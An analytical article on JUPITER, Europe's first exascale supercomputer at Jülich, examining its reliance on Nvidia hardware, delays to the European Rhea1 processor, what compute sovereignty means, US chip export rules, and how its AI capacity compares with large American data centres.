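# JUPITER, Nvidia and European AI sovereignty: the debate over Europe's first exascale supercomputer

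## What is JUPITER, and which parts of it are European?

JUPITER is a supercomputer at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a public research centre in western Germany. It is the fastest system in Europe on the standard world ranking and the first in Europe to reach exascale, meaning at least 10^18 calculations per second. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the European commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva inaugurated it on 5 September 2025. Politicians have presented it as a step toward European technological sovereignty. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on its hardware, most of which comes from the American chip company Nvidia.

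The Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC), which designed and runs JUPITER, is part of the research centre and has about 340 employees, 225 of them scientists. The buyer was the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a legal and funding body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), EuroHPC owns the machine outright and paid half the cost. The German federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the other half equally.

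The Jülich Supercomputing Centre's timeline (2025) begins with a national strategy in 2018, followed by the choice of Jülich as host in June 2022 and a contract in October 2023. The contract went to two European companies, ParTec of Germany and Eviden, which was then the supercomputing arm of the French group Atos. Eviden is now called Bull (NAISS, *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, 2026), and the French government has renationalised it (Kelly, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, 2026).

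### What the €500 million paid for

The €500 million usually quoted for JUPITER covers running the machine as well as building it, though some reports give it as the building cost alone. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany's Exascale "Jupiter" Supercomputer* breaks it into €273 million to Eviden and ParTec for hardware, software and services, and €227 million for power, cooling and operating staff. AFP's *Europe bets on supercomputer to catch up in AI race* (2025) also describes the €500 million as the cost of developing the system and running it for the next few years. The machine itself therefore took a little over half of the total. The €273 million excludes the large disk and tape stores attached to the machine, which were bought separately.

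The €273 million contract (about $315 million) looks low for what it bought. The Next Platform puts the list price of each of JUPITER's graphics processors (GPUs) at around $22,500, so the machine's 23,536 GPUs alone would cost about $530 million at list price. The Next Platform concludes that Nvidia gave Jülich a very good deal. This is an inference from list prices, since the price per chip is not public, but the contract total is hard to explain without a steep discount.

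### How fast it is

Supercomputer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A petaflop is 10^15 operations and an exaflop is 10^18, but when people use these terms for speed, they mean operations per second. EuroHPC JU estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need over four years to do what JUPITER can do in one second.

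A computer's FLOP/s figure depends on the number format used. A number can be stored in 64 bits (FP64), which keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, in 16 bits (FP16), or in 8 bits (FP8), which allows at most 256 different values. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. Simulations often need FP64 because small rounding errors can build up over a huge number of steps, as in a climate model, while AI training tolerates much less precision. Some reports therefore give JUPITER's speed as 1 exaflop and others as 70 or 80. The 1 exaflop figure is for FP64, the format that "exascale" strictly refers to, and the larger figures are theoretical ones for 8-bit AI arithmetic.

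The TOP500 world ranking comes out twice a year and counts only FP64 calculations, according to heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*. Its test, High Performance Linpack, has the machine solve one very large system of linear equations. JUPITER's system had about 22.5 million equations, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. Solving *n* equations this way takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations, here about 7.6 × 10^21, which would take a little over two hours at one exaflop per second.

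JUPITER first entered the TOP500 list in June 2025, in fourth place, with 793.4 petaflops. That result understates what the hardware can do, because the run used only 4,650 of the machine's 5,884 GPU nodes (servers), or 79%, according to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. In November 2025 JUPITER reached 1,000 petaflops, or one exaflop. It stayed fourth, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) counted it as the fourth exascale system on the list and the first outside the United States.

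At the inauguration, Schöne's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* forecast around 1.4 exaflops in FP64 once early problems were fixed, and a possible rise of one or two places in the TOP500. Neither has happened, and the list now gives JUPITER's theoretical peak as 1.226 exaflops. JUPITER has instead dropped a place to fifth, because a Chinese machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, entered the list at number one in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. Between them are three American machines, which Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* lists at 1.809 exaflops (El Capitan), 1.353 (Frontier) and 1.012 (Aurora). JUPITER is about one percent behind Aurora. The TOP500 (2026) announcement of 16 November reported no change in the top ten.

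The ranking of fifth in the world covers only machines whose owners chose to submit a result. Schöne points out that Amazon, Google and Meta do not submit theirs, and that Chinese operators generally have not either. The list is therefore a good guide to public research machines but a poor guide to who has the most computing power.

### Who designed and made the parts

JUPITER has two main computing parts of very unequal size. The Booster holds the GPUs and produced all of the results above. The Cluster, still unfinished, is for programs that run badly on GPUs or need ordinary processors for some steps.

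Each of the Booster's 5,884 nodes has four Nvidia GH200 "superchips". A GH200 joins a general-purpose processor, Grace, to a GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation. *JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025), a talk from the Jülich centre, lists the GPU as an H100 with 96 GB of memory, while The Next Platform calls it an H200. The centre's own description seems safer. Nvidia designed both chips, though the 72 processor cores in each Grace use a design from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner. Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan makes both chips.

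The network is Nvidia's as well. It uses InfiniBand, a technology Nvidia acquired when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox, and links about 25,400 connection points through 867 switches. Nvidia also has contractors manufacture the network chips. Programs that run across thousands of GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, so JUPITER's servers need a very fast network to work as one computer. JUPITER depends on American software too. According to TOP500, the ranking run used Nvidia's benchmark package, mathematics library and communication library, on an operating system from the American company Red Hat. The fast flash storage uses IBM software and devices, according to ParTec's account of how European JUPITER is.

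Eviden supplies the physical system around the chips, which consists of the BullSequana XH3000 racks, their node hardware and the water cooling. Its factory in Angers, in western France, builds these systems. There are about 125 Booster racks, each with 192 superchips and a connected load of 160 kilowatts. The cooling water enters at 36 °C and leaves at 43 °C, which is warm enough that, according to Schöne, the system needs no extra power for refrigeration units. The research centre plans to heat buildings on its campus with the waste heat. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* calls the machine the most energy-efficient of the exascale class, though much of that efficiency must come from the chips.

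ParTec's role is less clear. Lockwood lists it as the integrator, the firm that makes the components work as one system. The Next Platform thinks it is the prime contractor and suggests that its installation and other services were included to give a German company a share of the business. JUPITER's overall design also draws on European work. Its "modular" architecture lets one job use different kinds of hardware module together, an approach JSC has worked on since 2011.

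Europeans designed JUPITER's overall system, built the racks and assembled the machine, but the main processors, network and storage are American designs. According to The Next Platform, the original hope was for EuroHPC's first exascale machine to have a custom processor and a custom accelerator, both from European companies. Only the processor was kept, for use in the Cluster.

### Rhea1 and the Cluster

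The processor is Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl. SiPearl is the central firm in the European Processor Initiative, an EU-backed effort to bring the design of high-end processors back to Europe. Like Nvidia, SiPearl designs chips but does not manufacture them. Rhea1 has 80 cores and 64 GB of fast memory in the same package, which suits programs that spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

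JSC planned to put two Rhea1 chips in each of more than 1,300 nodes, over 2,600 chips in all, and expected about 5 petaflops from them in FP64, but the chips did not arrive as planned. SiPearl had originally meant to have Rhea1 ready in 2021. It sent the finished design to TSMC only in the summer of 2025, according to heise online's *Europe's first HPC ARM processor lands at TSMC*, and then planned to send out samples in early 2026. SiPearl first switched on a chip on 13 May 2026, heise online reported in *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026). The company's announcement, *Rhea1 brought to life, one giant leap for EU sovereignty* (2026), gave the end of 2026 for general availability, five years later than first planned. The delay has left Rhea1 with an outdated specification. Its memory is three generations old, and it is made with TSMC's N6 process, a refinement of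 7-nanometre technology, while the American company AMD planned to ship 2-nanometre server processors in the same year.

The order for Rhea1 chips also seems to have shrunk. HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026), a Hungarian trade report of 24 September, lists 162 Cluster nodes with two Rhea1 chips each and 582 with two AMD Epyc processors each. If that is right, the number of Rhea1 chips has fallen from more than 2,600 to 324, and AMD supplies the processors for most of the Cluster's nodes.

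The new configuration is probably real, but it rests on a single unconfirmed report. SiPearl, Bull and JSC have not publicly confirmed it, and in September 2026 EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* still described the Cluster as a Rhea1 system and did not mention AMD. The Hungarian report also says that construction of JUPITER has just begun, although JUPITER was inaugurated a year earlier, and this error makes the report less credible. However, its figures are very specific, its count of Booster nodes is correct, and a partial switch to AMD would be expected from a centre that had waited years for a processor.

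The share of JUPITER's computing power that comes from European-designed processors is tiny under either plan:

- With the original 2,600 chips, Rhea1 would supply about 5 petaflops beside the Booster's 1,000, or 0.5% of the total.
- With 324 chips at the same speed per chip, it would supply about 0.6 petaflops, or 0.06%. The AMD nodes would add several petaflops more, all of them American-designed.
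- Until the Rhea1 nodes are running, the share is zero.

FLOP/s understates the usefulness of Rhea1, because the Cluster is meant for programs that run badly on GPUs. A researcher with such a program may get more from one Rhea1 node than from a rack of GH200s. Rhea1's share of the machine is larger when measured by node count, at about 18% under the original plan and about 2.4% under the reported one.

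Calling Rhea1 "European-designed" is generous. SiPearl laid out the chip, but its cores are Arm's standard Neoverse V1, which Amazon also used in its Graviton3 processor, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.

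## Does a supercomputer built on Nvidia chips make Europe more sovereign?

JUPITER gives Europe control over how a very large computer runs, but little control over whether it can buy the next one. Compute sovereignty is the ability to obtain, run and renew computing power without another state or a foreign company being able to stop it. Much of the dispute comes from people using "sovereignty" for both running a computer and being able to replace it.

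### The claims and the main objection

At the inauguration, Merz said that Germany and Europe needed "sovereign computing capacities" to match those of their competitors, and AFP reports that he called this a matter of national security as well as competitiveness. In June 2025, Anders Jensen, the executive director of EuroHPC, described JUPITER as a leap into "the future of science, technology and sovereignty", according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). In EuroHPC JU's inauguration announcement, he said the machine would drive technological sovereignty, among other things. Neither Merz nor Jensen explained which kind of dependence JUPITER would reduce.

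Astrid Lambrecht, who chairs the board of Forschungszentrum Jülich, said in a Helmholtz interview, *Keeping up with the US and China*, that JUPITER provides the computing power needed for "data and model sovereignty". On this view, Europeans can train their own AI models, on their own data and to their own standards, without going through a foreign company. This claim is about who controls the data and the models, so it can hold even though the chips are American. Later in the interview, Lambrecht also called JUPITER a decisive step toward technological sovereignty, which is a much bigger claim and harder to defend.

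Schöne wrote at the time of the inauguration that Europe lacks the expertise to build supercomputers without American help. That seems right for machines of this class, given how the plan for European chips in JUPITER turned out. The Next Platform agrees that the EU cannot practically become independent of Nvidia's GPUs, but adds that no other nation can either.

Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, offer a more useful way to argue about this. They distinguish three kinds of sovereignty:

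- Data sovereignty means that data stay subject to the rules of the jurisdiction they came from, wherever they are stored.
- Operational sovereignty is the degree to which a customer can see and control what its provider does.
- Technological sovereignty includes being able to keep operating when cut off from the technology's supplier.

They also give the best short argument for JUPITER's defenders, that a marathon winner is no less "national" for running in foreign shoes, though they call it wildly oversimplified. The comparison no longer holds when the chips need replacing and Europe has to rely on a foreign supplier again.

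### Who can read the data, and who can switch the machine off

German companies that need a lot of computing power mostly rent it from American hyperscalers such as Google or Amazon, according to Handelsblatt's *Merz startet Supercomputer „Jupiter“* (2025). American law lets US authorities demand data from these companies even when the servers are in Europe. Handelsblatt reports that Anton Carniaux, the legal chief of Microsoft France, confirmed this under oath in June 2025. His testimony to a French Senate inquiry was slightly narrower. He said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, and added that this had never happened. Even so, the lack of a guarantee is a problem for a hospital or a defence company.

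JUPITER is in a much better position. The best-known of these laws, the CLOUD Act of 2018, covers data that a provider under US jurisdiction possesses or controls. JUPITER's owner and operator are both European public bodies. Nvidia and IBM supplied parts of it, but selling equipment does not give a company custody of the data stored on it, so neither should have anything to hand over under a US court order. The remaining risk is technical. Chips and network cards run closed low-level software, which could contain a flaw or backdoor that Jülich's staff cannot easily find. There is no public evidence of either in JUPITER.

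A cloud provider can also suspend a customer's account at once, by its own choice or on its government's orders. At JUPITER, JSC's own staff control the power supply, network and user accounts, and Nvidia has no known means of shutting the machine down from outside. If all contact with Nvidia ended, the installed chips and software should keep working, so JUPITER would pass the disconnection test in Kyosovska and Renda's third definition, at least for a while.

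Owning the machine gives Europe more control than renting would, but this depends on Nvidia being willing to sell its chips outright. Kyosovska and Renda noted in 2025 that Google offered its own AI chips, called TPUs, only through its cloud. A European centre that relied on TPUs would have controlled neither the machine nor the chip design. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University who advises the European Commission, also warns that Europe could fall into an even more problematic dependence on American services and software if it fails to keep pace (Isermann, 2025, *Jupiter Supercomputer*).

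### Spare parts, updates and the next purchase

JUPITER's independence from Nvidia weakens with time, because parts fail. Thomas Lippert, a director of JSC, said at the inauguration that failures of up to five percent were normal at the start and that the manufacturer replaced the parts free of charge under its contract, Schöne reports. But Eviden and ParTec have to get replacement superchips from Nvidia. In a pessimistic case where five percent of the nodes failed every year and nobody could replace them, about 77% of the machine would still be working after five years. An embargo on parts would therefore take years to cripple JUPITER, and a stock of spares would delay that further.

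Losing software updates could become a problem sooner. JUPITER uses Nvidia's full set of software, including the drivers that let programs use the GPUs. Existing programs would keep running without updates, but new versions of AI software often require recent drivers, and a machine open to many outside users needs security fixes. Jülich could manage for some time with increasingly outdated software and stricter access rules.

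Europe will depend most on foreign suppliers for its next purchase. Lambrecht puts the usual life of a supercomputer at about five years, so JUPITER's owners will need a replacement, or a major new module, around 2030. Kyosovska and Renda analyse the EU's position using a standard idea from negotiation theory, that a buyer is only as strong as its best alternative to a deal. They find virtually no alternative to non-European GPUs for the large AI data centres that the EU is planning. Buying Chinese chips could bring American retaliation, and insisting on a design "made in Europe" would, in their words, "unavoidably kill competitiveness". The argument applies equally to JUPITER's successor.

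A buyer with no alternative would expect to pay a lot, but EuroHPC seems to have bought JUPITER's chips at a steep discount. Nvidia most likely agreed to this because it wanted its chips in Europe's first exascale machine. EuroHPC's bargaining power depends on Nvidia's interest in the deal, and may be gone by 2030.

The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI GPUs that Europe relies on at roughly 85%. It also reports that 18 members of the European Parliament have warned that the EU's planned AI gigafactories could deepen the dependence on American chips. It mainly argues that access to computing power does not bring control over it. The argument is strongest for rented GPUs, the article's main subject. The article concedes that publicly owned machines bring several benefits, including trained engineers and institutions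 that could use European chips if good ones arrived.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Even if a rival offered an equally good chip at the same price, switching to it would take work. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is a set of tools and ready-made libraries for writing programs that run on its GPUs. A program written in CUDA does not run on a GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, until someone translates it. AMD has its own open-source platform, ROCm.

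How much work it takes to move a program from Nvidia to AMD chips depends on how it was written. Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch, which has versions for both, so an ordinary training program may need few changes. The move is harder if a team has written its own low-level CUDA code to gain speed. European developers have already done serious AI training without CUDA. The Finnish company Silo AI, which AMD has since bought, trained its open-source language models on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland with AMD chips.

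Scientific simulation software is probably harder to move off Nvidia chips. Sohel Sebastian Herff, who leads JSC's office for industrial users, says in DirectIndustry's *Europe’s Supercomputing Ambition* (2026) that many research codes were written for ordinary processors. Moving them to GPUs means restructuring them or sometimes rewriting them from scratch, then making them work across many GPUs at once. A research group that has just spent years doing this for Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to stay with Nvidia.

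Kyosovska and Renda are not very worried about American competitors. They argue that firms such as AMD design their chips to work alongside Nvidia's and to be compatible with CUDA, so a data centre could have 80% Nvidia GPUs and 20% from others. This overstates how easy it is to mix chips, because AMD's tools can translate CUDA source code but the translated code still needs testing and tuning. Kyosovska and Renda worry more that CUDA will become the industry standard and give Nvidia control over the software built on top of it. Nvidia might also open CUDA to other chips in name while making sure that only its own GPUs run at full speed.

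They propose that the EU require Nvidia to open CUDA to other vendors on neutral terms, and that publicly funded centres use open-source software and portable program formats. The first proposal is hard to reconcile with the weak bargaining position they describe. The second is much more practical, because EuroHPC writes the tenders for its own machines.

### What the United States has done with chip exports

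The United States has twice in two years written rules that could limit what Europeans do with Nvidia chips. Neither has affected JUPITER.

The first was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department published on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers for the purchase of advanced AI chips. Ten EU countries, including Germany, were in the top tier, with few restrictions. The other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Luxembourg, faced limits on quantity. The rule would have divided the EU's single market and EuroHPC, which has machines in both groups. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. Germany's place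 in the top tier would have protected JUPITER even if the rule had been enforced.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, formally repealed most of that rule only in November 2026, as part of a new one. The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies that use American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop them from getting around existing limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

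"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100-class GPU rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 of JUPITER's 23,536 GPUs, or 3% of the machine. There is no sign that Chinese-owned companies use anything like that much of JUPITER. The ownership test would also cover companies that are not obviously Chinese, such as Sweden's Volvo Cars, whose parent, Geely, has its headquarters in China.

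Two other features of the rule matter more for Europe than the threshold. First, it covers later changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale, so the United States is claiming a say over whom a data centre serves after the chips have been paid for and installed. Second, data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States could therefore put pressure on a European operator by refusing to supply its next machine, even if it had no way to turn off the current one.

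The rule also shows how quickly a country's position can change. It took effect three days after it was filed and added licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though not to any EU country. The United States still looks unlikely to cut off Germany, since Nvidia would lose a large market and an alliance would be damaged. But Europe's protection depends on American policy, which changed direction twice between January 2025 and November 2026.

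### AMD, Rhea2 and DARE

Europe's most mature alternative to Nvidia is AMD, which is also American. LUMI has about 11,900 AMD GPUs, and the Hunter supercomputer in Stuttgart also uses AMD chips. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Alice Recoque, the French exascale machine, will have AMD's MI430X accelerators. Buying from two suppliers gives EuroHPC a better bargaining position on price and keeps some European programmers in practice outside CUDA. It does not protect Europe from the US government, because the same American export rules cover both companies. Those rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so having TSMC make the chips in Taiwan does not help.

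Alice Recoque will also use Rhea2, SiPearl's successor to Rhea1, with 128 cores instead of 80. Rhea2 is a general-purpose processor, so it does not replace the GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic in a machine of this type. Alice Recoque's GPUs will be American. SiPearl's record with Rhea1 is a reason to doubt any delivery date for Rhea2.

The more ambitious project is DARE, short for Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe, which EuroHPC funds and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates. It began in March 2025 with a first phase of three years and a budget of €240 million. Its partners are developing a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for scientific computing and a chip for running trained AI models. All three use RISC-V, an open instruction set, which is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Arm charges for the use of its instruction set, but anyone may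 design a RISC-V chip without a licence fee or permission. Kyosovska and Renda see this as a chance for Europe to regain control over processor design.

DARE is unlikely to free JUPITER's successor from American GPUs. Its first-phase budget is smaller than the €273 million contract for JUPITER, and it has to cover three chips and their software. None of the three is meant to directly replace the GPUs that train the largest AI models. Even with an open instruction set, Europe would still lack a company that manufactures leading-edge chips.

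Kyosovska and Renda advise Europe to "buy American" now while gradually learning to "build European". JUPITER fits this advice well. Whether it brings Europe closer to sovereignty depends on learning to "build European", where Europe has achieved much less so far.

### How Jülich and EuroHPC have responded

Neither JSC nor EuroHPC seems to have replied publicly and directly to the criticism that JUPITER depends on Nvidia. In an interview summarised by EuroCC Greece, Jensen cited JUPITER's architecture, energy-efficient design and European-developed technologies as signs of Europe's commitment to digital sovereignty. Lippert, in a statement published by the European Commission, called the machine's modular concept "a genuine European technology". Both make fair points about European engineering, but neither addresses chip supply.

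Herff comes closest to an answer when he tells DirectIndustry that researchers want "codes that can be used independently of the vendor", because nobody knows what will happen. The magazine adds that other German centres have chosen AMD and Intel while Jülich relies mainly on Nvidia, and presents this as a deliberate way to avoid dependence on one company. That makes sense as a national strategy, since German researchers can then test their programs on several kinds of chip.

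Recent purchases make this argument less convincing. *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026) reports Nvidia's June 2026 count of 35 systems in development across Europe. They include EuroHPC machines in Spain and Sweden and an Italian system with over 8,000 GPUs. Stuttgart is getting more than 850 Nvidia GPUs for its new AI system, HammerHAI. The count is Nvidia's own and mixes large and small systems (the Swedish one has only 400 GPUs), so it is a poor measure of market share. But it does show that public centres are choosing Nvidia for their new AI machines, including Stuttgart, whose Hunter system runs on AMD.

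Jülich has moved closer to Nvidia. On 28 October 2026 the JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF), which helps companies and researchers use the machine for AI, announced a collaboration with Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. According to Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026), start-ups will be able to reach JAIF through Nvidia's Inception portal as well as JAIF's own application channels. Nvidia will also provide training and mentoring. Lippert said the collaboration strongly supports JAIF's goals. JSC already has an Nvidia Application Lab on its site.

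The announcement twice calls the wider offer "vendor-neutral". That is defensible if it means that JAIF has other partners and that a start-up can apply without joining Nvidia's programme. It is a strange description of the collaboration itself, in which Nvidia helps recruit users for a machine with Nvidia chips and then trains them. The help is probably useful, since a start-up with a few months of computing time needs to get its programs working quickly. But companies that learn to build AI this way will find it harder to leave CUDA later, and the announcement does not commit JAIF to helping them keep their programs portable.

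## How does JUPITER compare with American and Chinese AI computing?

For AI work, JUPITER is about as powerful as one of Meta's large clusters was in 2024. The largest American site now has about 60 times JUPITER's AI computing power, and the largest Chinese site with a public estimate has five or six times as much as JUPITER. JUPITER ranks fifth in the TOP500, but that ranking tests only FP64 arithmetic, and most of the big AI sites have never entered it.

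### Why the TOP500 misleads about AI

Chips differ widely in how much they speed up when they work with shorter numbers. According to *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025), each of JUPITER's Nvidia chips has a peak FP16 speed of 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second), compared with 383 for each AMD chip in the American exascale machine Frontier. Frontier is 35% faster in the TOP500 test, but its FP16 peak is about 15 exaflops, against 23 for JUPITER, even though it has more chips. The TOP500 ranking is an even worse guide to the newest AI sites, because Nvidia's recent GB300 chip has very little FP64 hardware.

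Microsoft submitted a result for its Eagle system, which ranked fifth on the TOP500 list in November 2025, heise online reports. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, has only general-purpose processors and no GPUs, according to *Wer führt die TOP500 2026 an?* (Seyfferth, 2026). Its lead over JUPITER in FP64 therefore probably doesn't carry over to AI. The list is gradually losing significance as AI data centres grow, according to heise online, which is fair for AI but less so for simulation.

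### 40, 70, 80 or 90 exaflops

Published figures for JUPITER's AI speed range from 40 to 90 exaflops. These are theoretical peaks for 8-bit calculations, and they differ mainly because some include a feature that Nvidia calls sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model's weights are zero, the chip can skip them, which doubles its peak speed. Developers normally train models without this pattern of zeros, so the doubling rarely helps with training.

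Multiplying the speeds that Herten and colleagues list by JUPITER's 23,536 chips gives these peaks:

| Number format | Per chip (teraflops) | Whole machine (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 989 | 23 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 47 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 93 |

The state science ministry's figure of more than 40 exaflops (MKW NRW, 2025) is therefore for FP8 without sparsity. The "up to 90 exaflops" in NVIDIA's *Now Live* includes sparsity, though Nvidia gives no number format. EuroHPC JU (2025) gives 80 exaflops, explicitly for 8-bit precision with sparsity. Schöne gives over 70 and mentions only FP8, but that figure must also include sparsity, because the chips reach at most 47 exaflops without it.

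The gap between 70 or 80 exaflops and 93 may come from clock speed. TOP500's theoretical FP64 peak for JUPITER works out at about 52 teraflops per chip, compared with a nominal 67. Reducing 93 exaflops by the same proportion gives about 73. None of the organisations has explained its figure, so this is a guess.

JUPITER's 23 exaflops in FP16 is the most useful number for comparing it with other clusters, because many large training runs have used 16-bit numbers and most published comparisons use 16-bit performance. Training in FP8 can at best double the speed.

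### The largest American sites

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company documents. It measures their computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. JUPITER's chips each contain a GPU of the same generation with the same FP16 speed, so JUPITER has about 23,500 H100-equivalents. The table compares it with the five largest sites tracked by Epoch AI in late November 2026.

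| Site (owner) | H100-equivalents | Multiple of JUPITER | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 63 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 43 | 824 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 35 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 33 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 33 | 636 |
| JUPITER | 23,500 | 1 | 20 |

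JUPITER's 125 racks have a connected load of 20 megawatts, but the machine usually draws less, around 11 megawatts on average according to AFP. JUPITER is much smaller than Colossus 2 but uses about as much power per unit of AI computing.

The American figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if the computing estimate were off by that much, Colossus 2 would still have at least 45 times JUPITER's computing capacity. The sites also change quickly. On 6 November the same ranking listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. If the later figure reflects new equipment rather than a revised estimate, the site added 15 times JUPITER's connected load within weeks.

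Chip counts understate the gap in computing power, because newer chips each do more work. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, gives 670,000 accelerators for the whole Memphis campus of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is 28 times JUPITER's count. Epoch AI's model puts the capital cost of the campus at $48.7 billion, against roughly $315 million for JUPITER's hardware contract. This ratio of about 150 exaggerates the difference in machines, since a campus also needs buildings and power supply, and JUPITER's owners seem to have got a steep discount. SpaceXAI was still expanding in September, when *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company was heading for 1.44 million GPUs.

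JUPITER looked much stronger against other AI systems when its owners were planning it. Data Centre Solutions' *NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchip powers JUPITER*, an early announcement, called it the "world's most powerful AI system". In September 2024, while JUPITER was under construction, *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) used preliminary data to compare it with the largest known AI clusters. It put JUPITER at 23.8 exaflops in FP16, almost level with each of two Meta clusters at 24.3. Musk's first Memphis cluster, with 100,000 H100s, was four times as fast as JUPITER.

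By JUPITER's inauguration a year later, the largest site in Epoch AI's data had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 13 times as many as JUPITER. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Bas and Acelas had predicted that Europe's public machines would fall short of what the big companies were planning, but the gap has grown larger than their list of planned clusters suggested. The biggest cluster on that list, a rumoured xAI project, was 28 times JUPITER's size, and Colossus 2 is already more than twice as large as that project.

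### How long would JUPITER take to train a large model?

The time for a training run depends on how many operations it needs and how many the machine really performs each day:

Training days = total operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. With 24,000 chips, 10^15 FP16 operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 35%, which is reasonable for a well-run project, JUPITER performs about 7 × 10^23 operations in a day (86,400 seconds).

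This assumes that one project has the whole machine. An AI team can get close to that, at least briefly. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*, a 2026 paper on training an atmospheric model, reports access to about 5,200 of the 5,884 nodes. A run on that many nodes would take about 15% longer than the formula gives for 24,000 chips.

Handelsblatt wrote in September 2025 that JUPITER could train language models of GPT-5's size in a few weeks. OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-5 took. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which JUPITER would need about four weeks to perform. Training xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 or so, which would take JUPITER about two years.

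In six weeks JUPITER could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, one and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. Handelsblatt's statement is right only if OpenAI trained GPT-5 with hardly more computing than GPT-4, a model two years older, which seems unlikely. If GPT-5 took 10^26 operations, JUPITER would need four and a half months in FP16, or somewhat over two months if FP8 doubled the speed. A company would also need computing power for the many experiments before the final run.

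At the same utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days. SpaceXAI may not devote the whole site to one run, however, because operators can split a data centre among many jobs and users, as Epoch AI points out.

In the MKW NRW press release, the ministry makes the more modest claim that the full machine can train a model with more than 100 billion parameters in less than a week. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. By that rule, JUPITER could train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens in a week, which is enough text to make the claim plausible.

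### "Internationally competitive" and "on an equal footing"

Lippert told AFP at the inauguration that JUPITER was the first supercomputer in Europe that could count as internationally competitive for training AI models. Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer that was already running, is the obvious rival for that description. It has 10,752 GH200 chips, according to *Apertus* (2025), which describes the open language models trained on it. JUPITER has a little more than twice as many of the same chips.

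The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls this a first for academia at that scale, and describes how the team overcame storage bottlenecks and stabilised the network between chips. JUPITER has a 2.2-fold advantage over Alps, while the best American site had a 13-fold advantage over JUPITER when Lippert spoke. It is therefore hard to define "internationally competitive" in relation to the leading companies in a way that includes JUPITER but excludes Alps.

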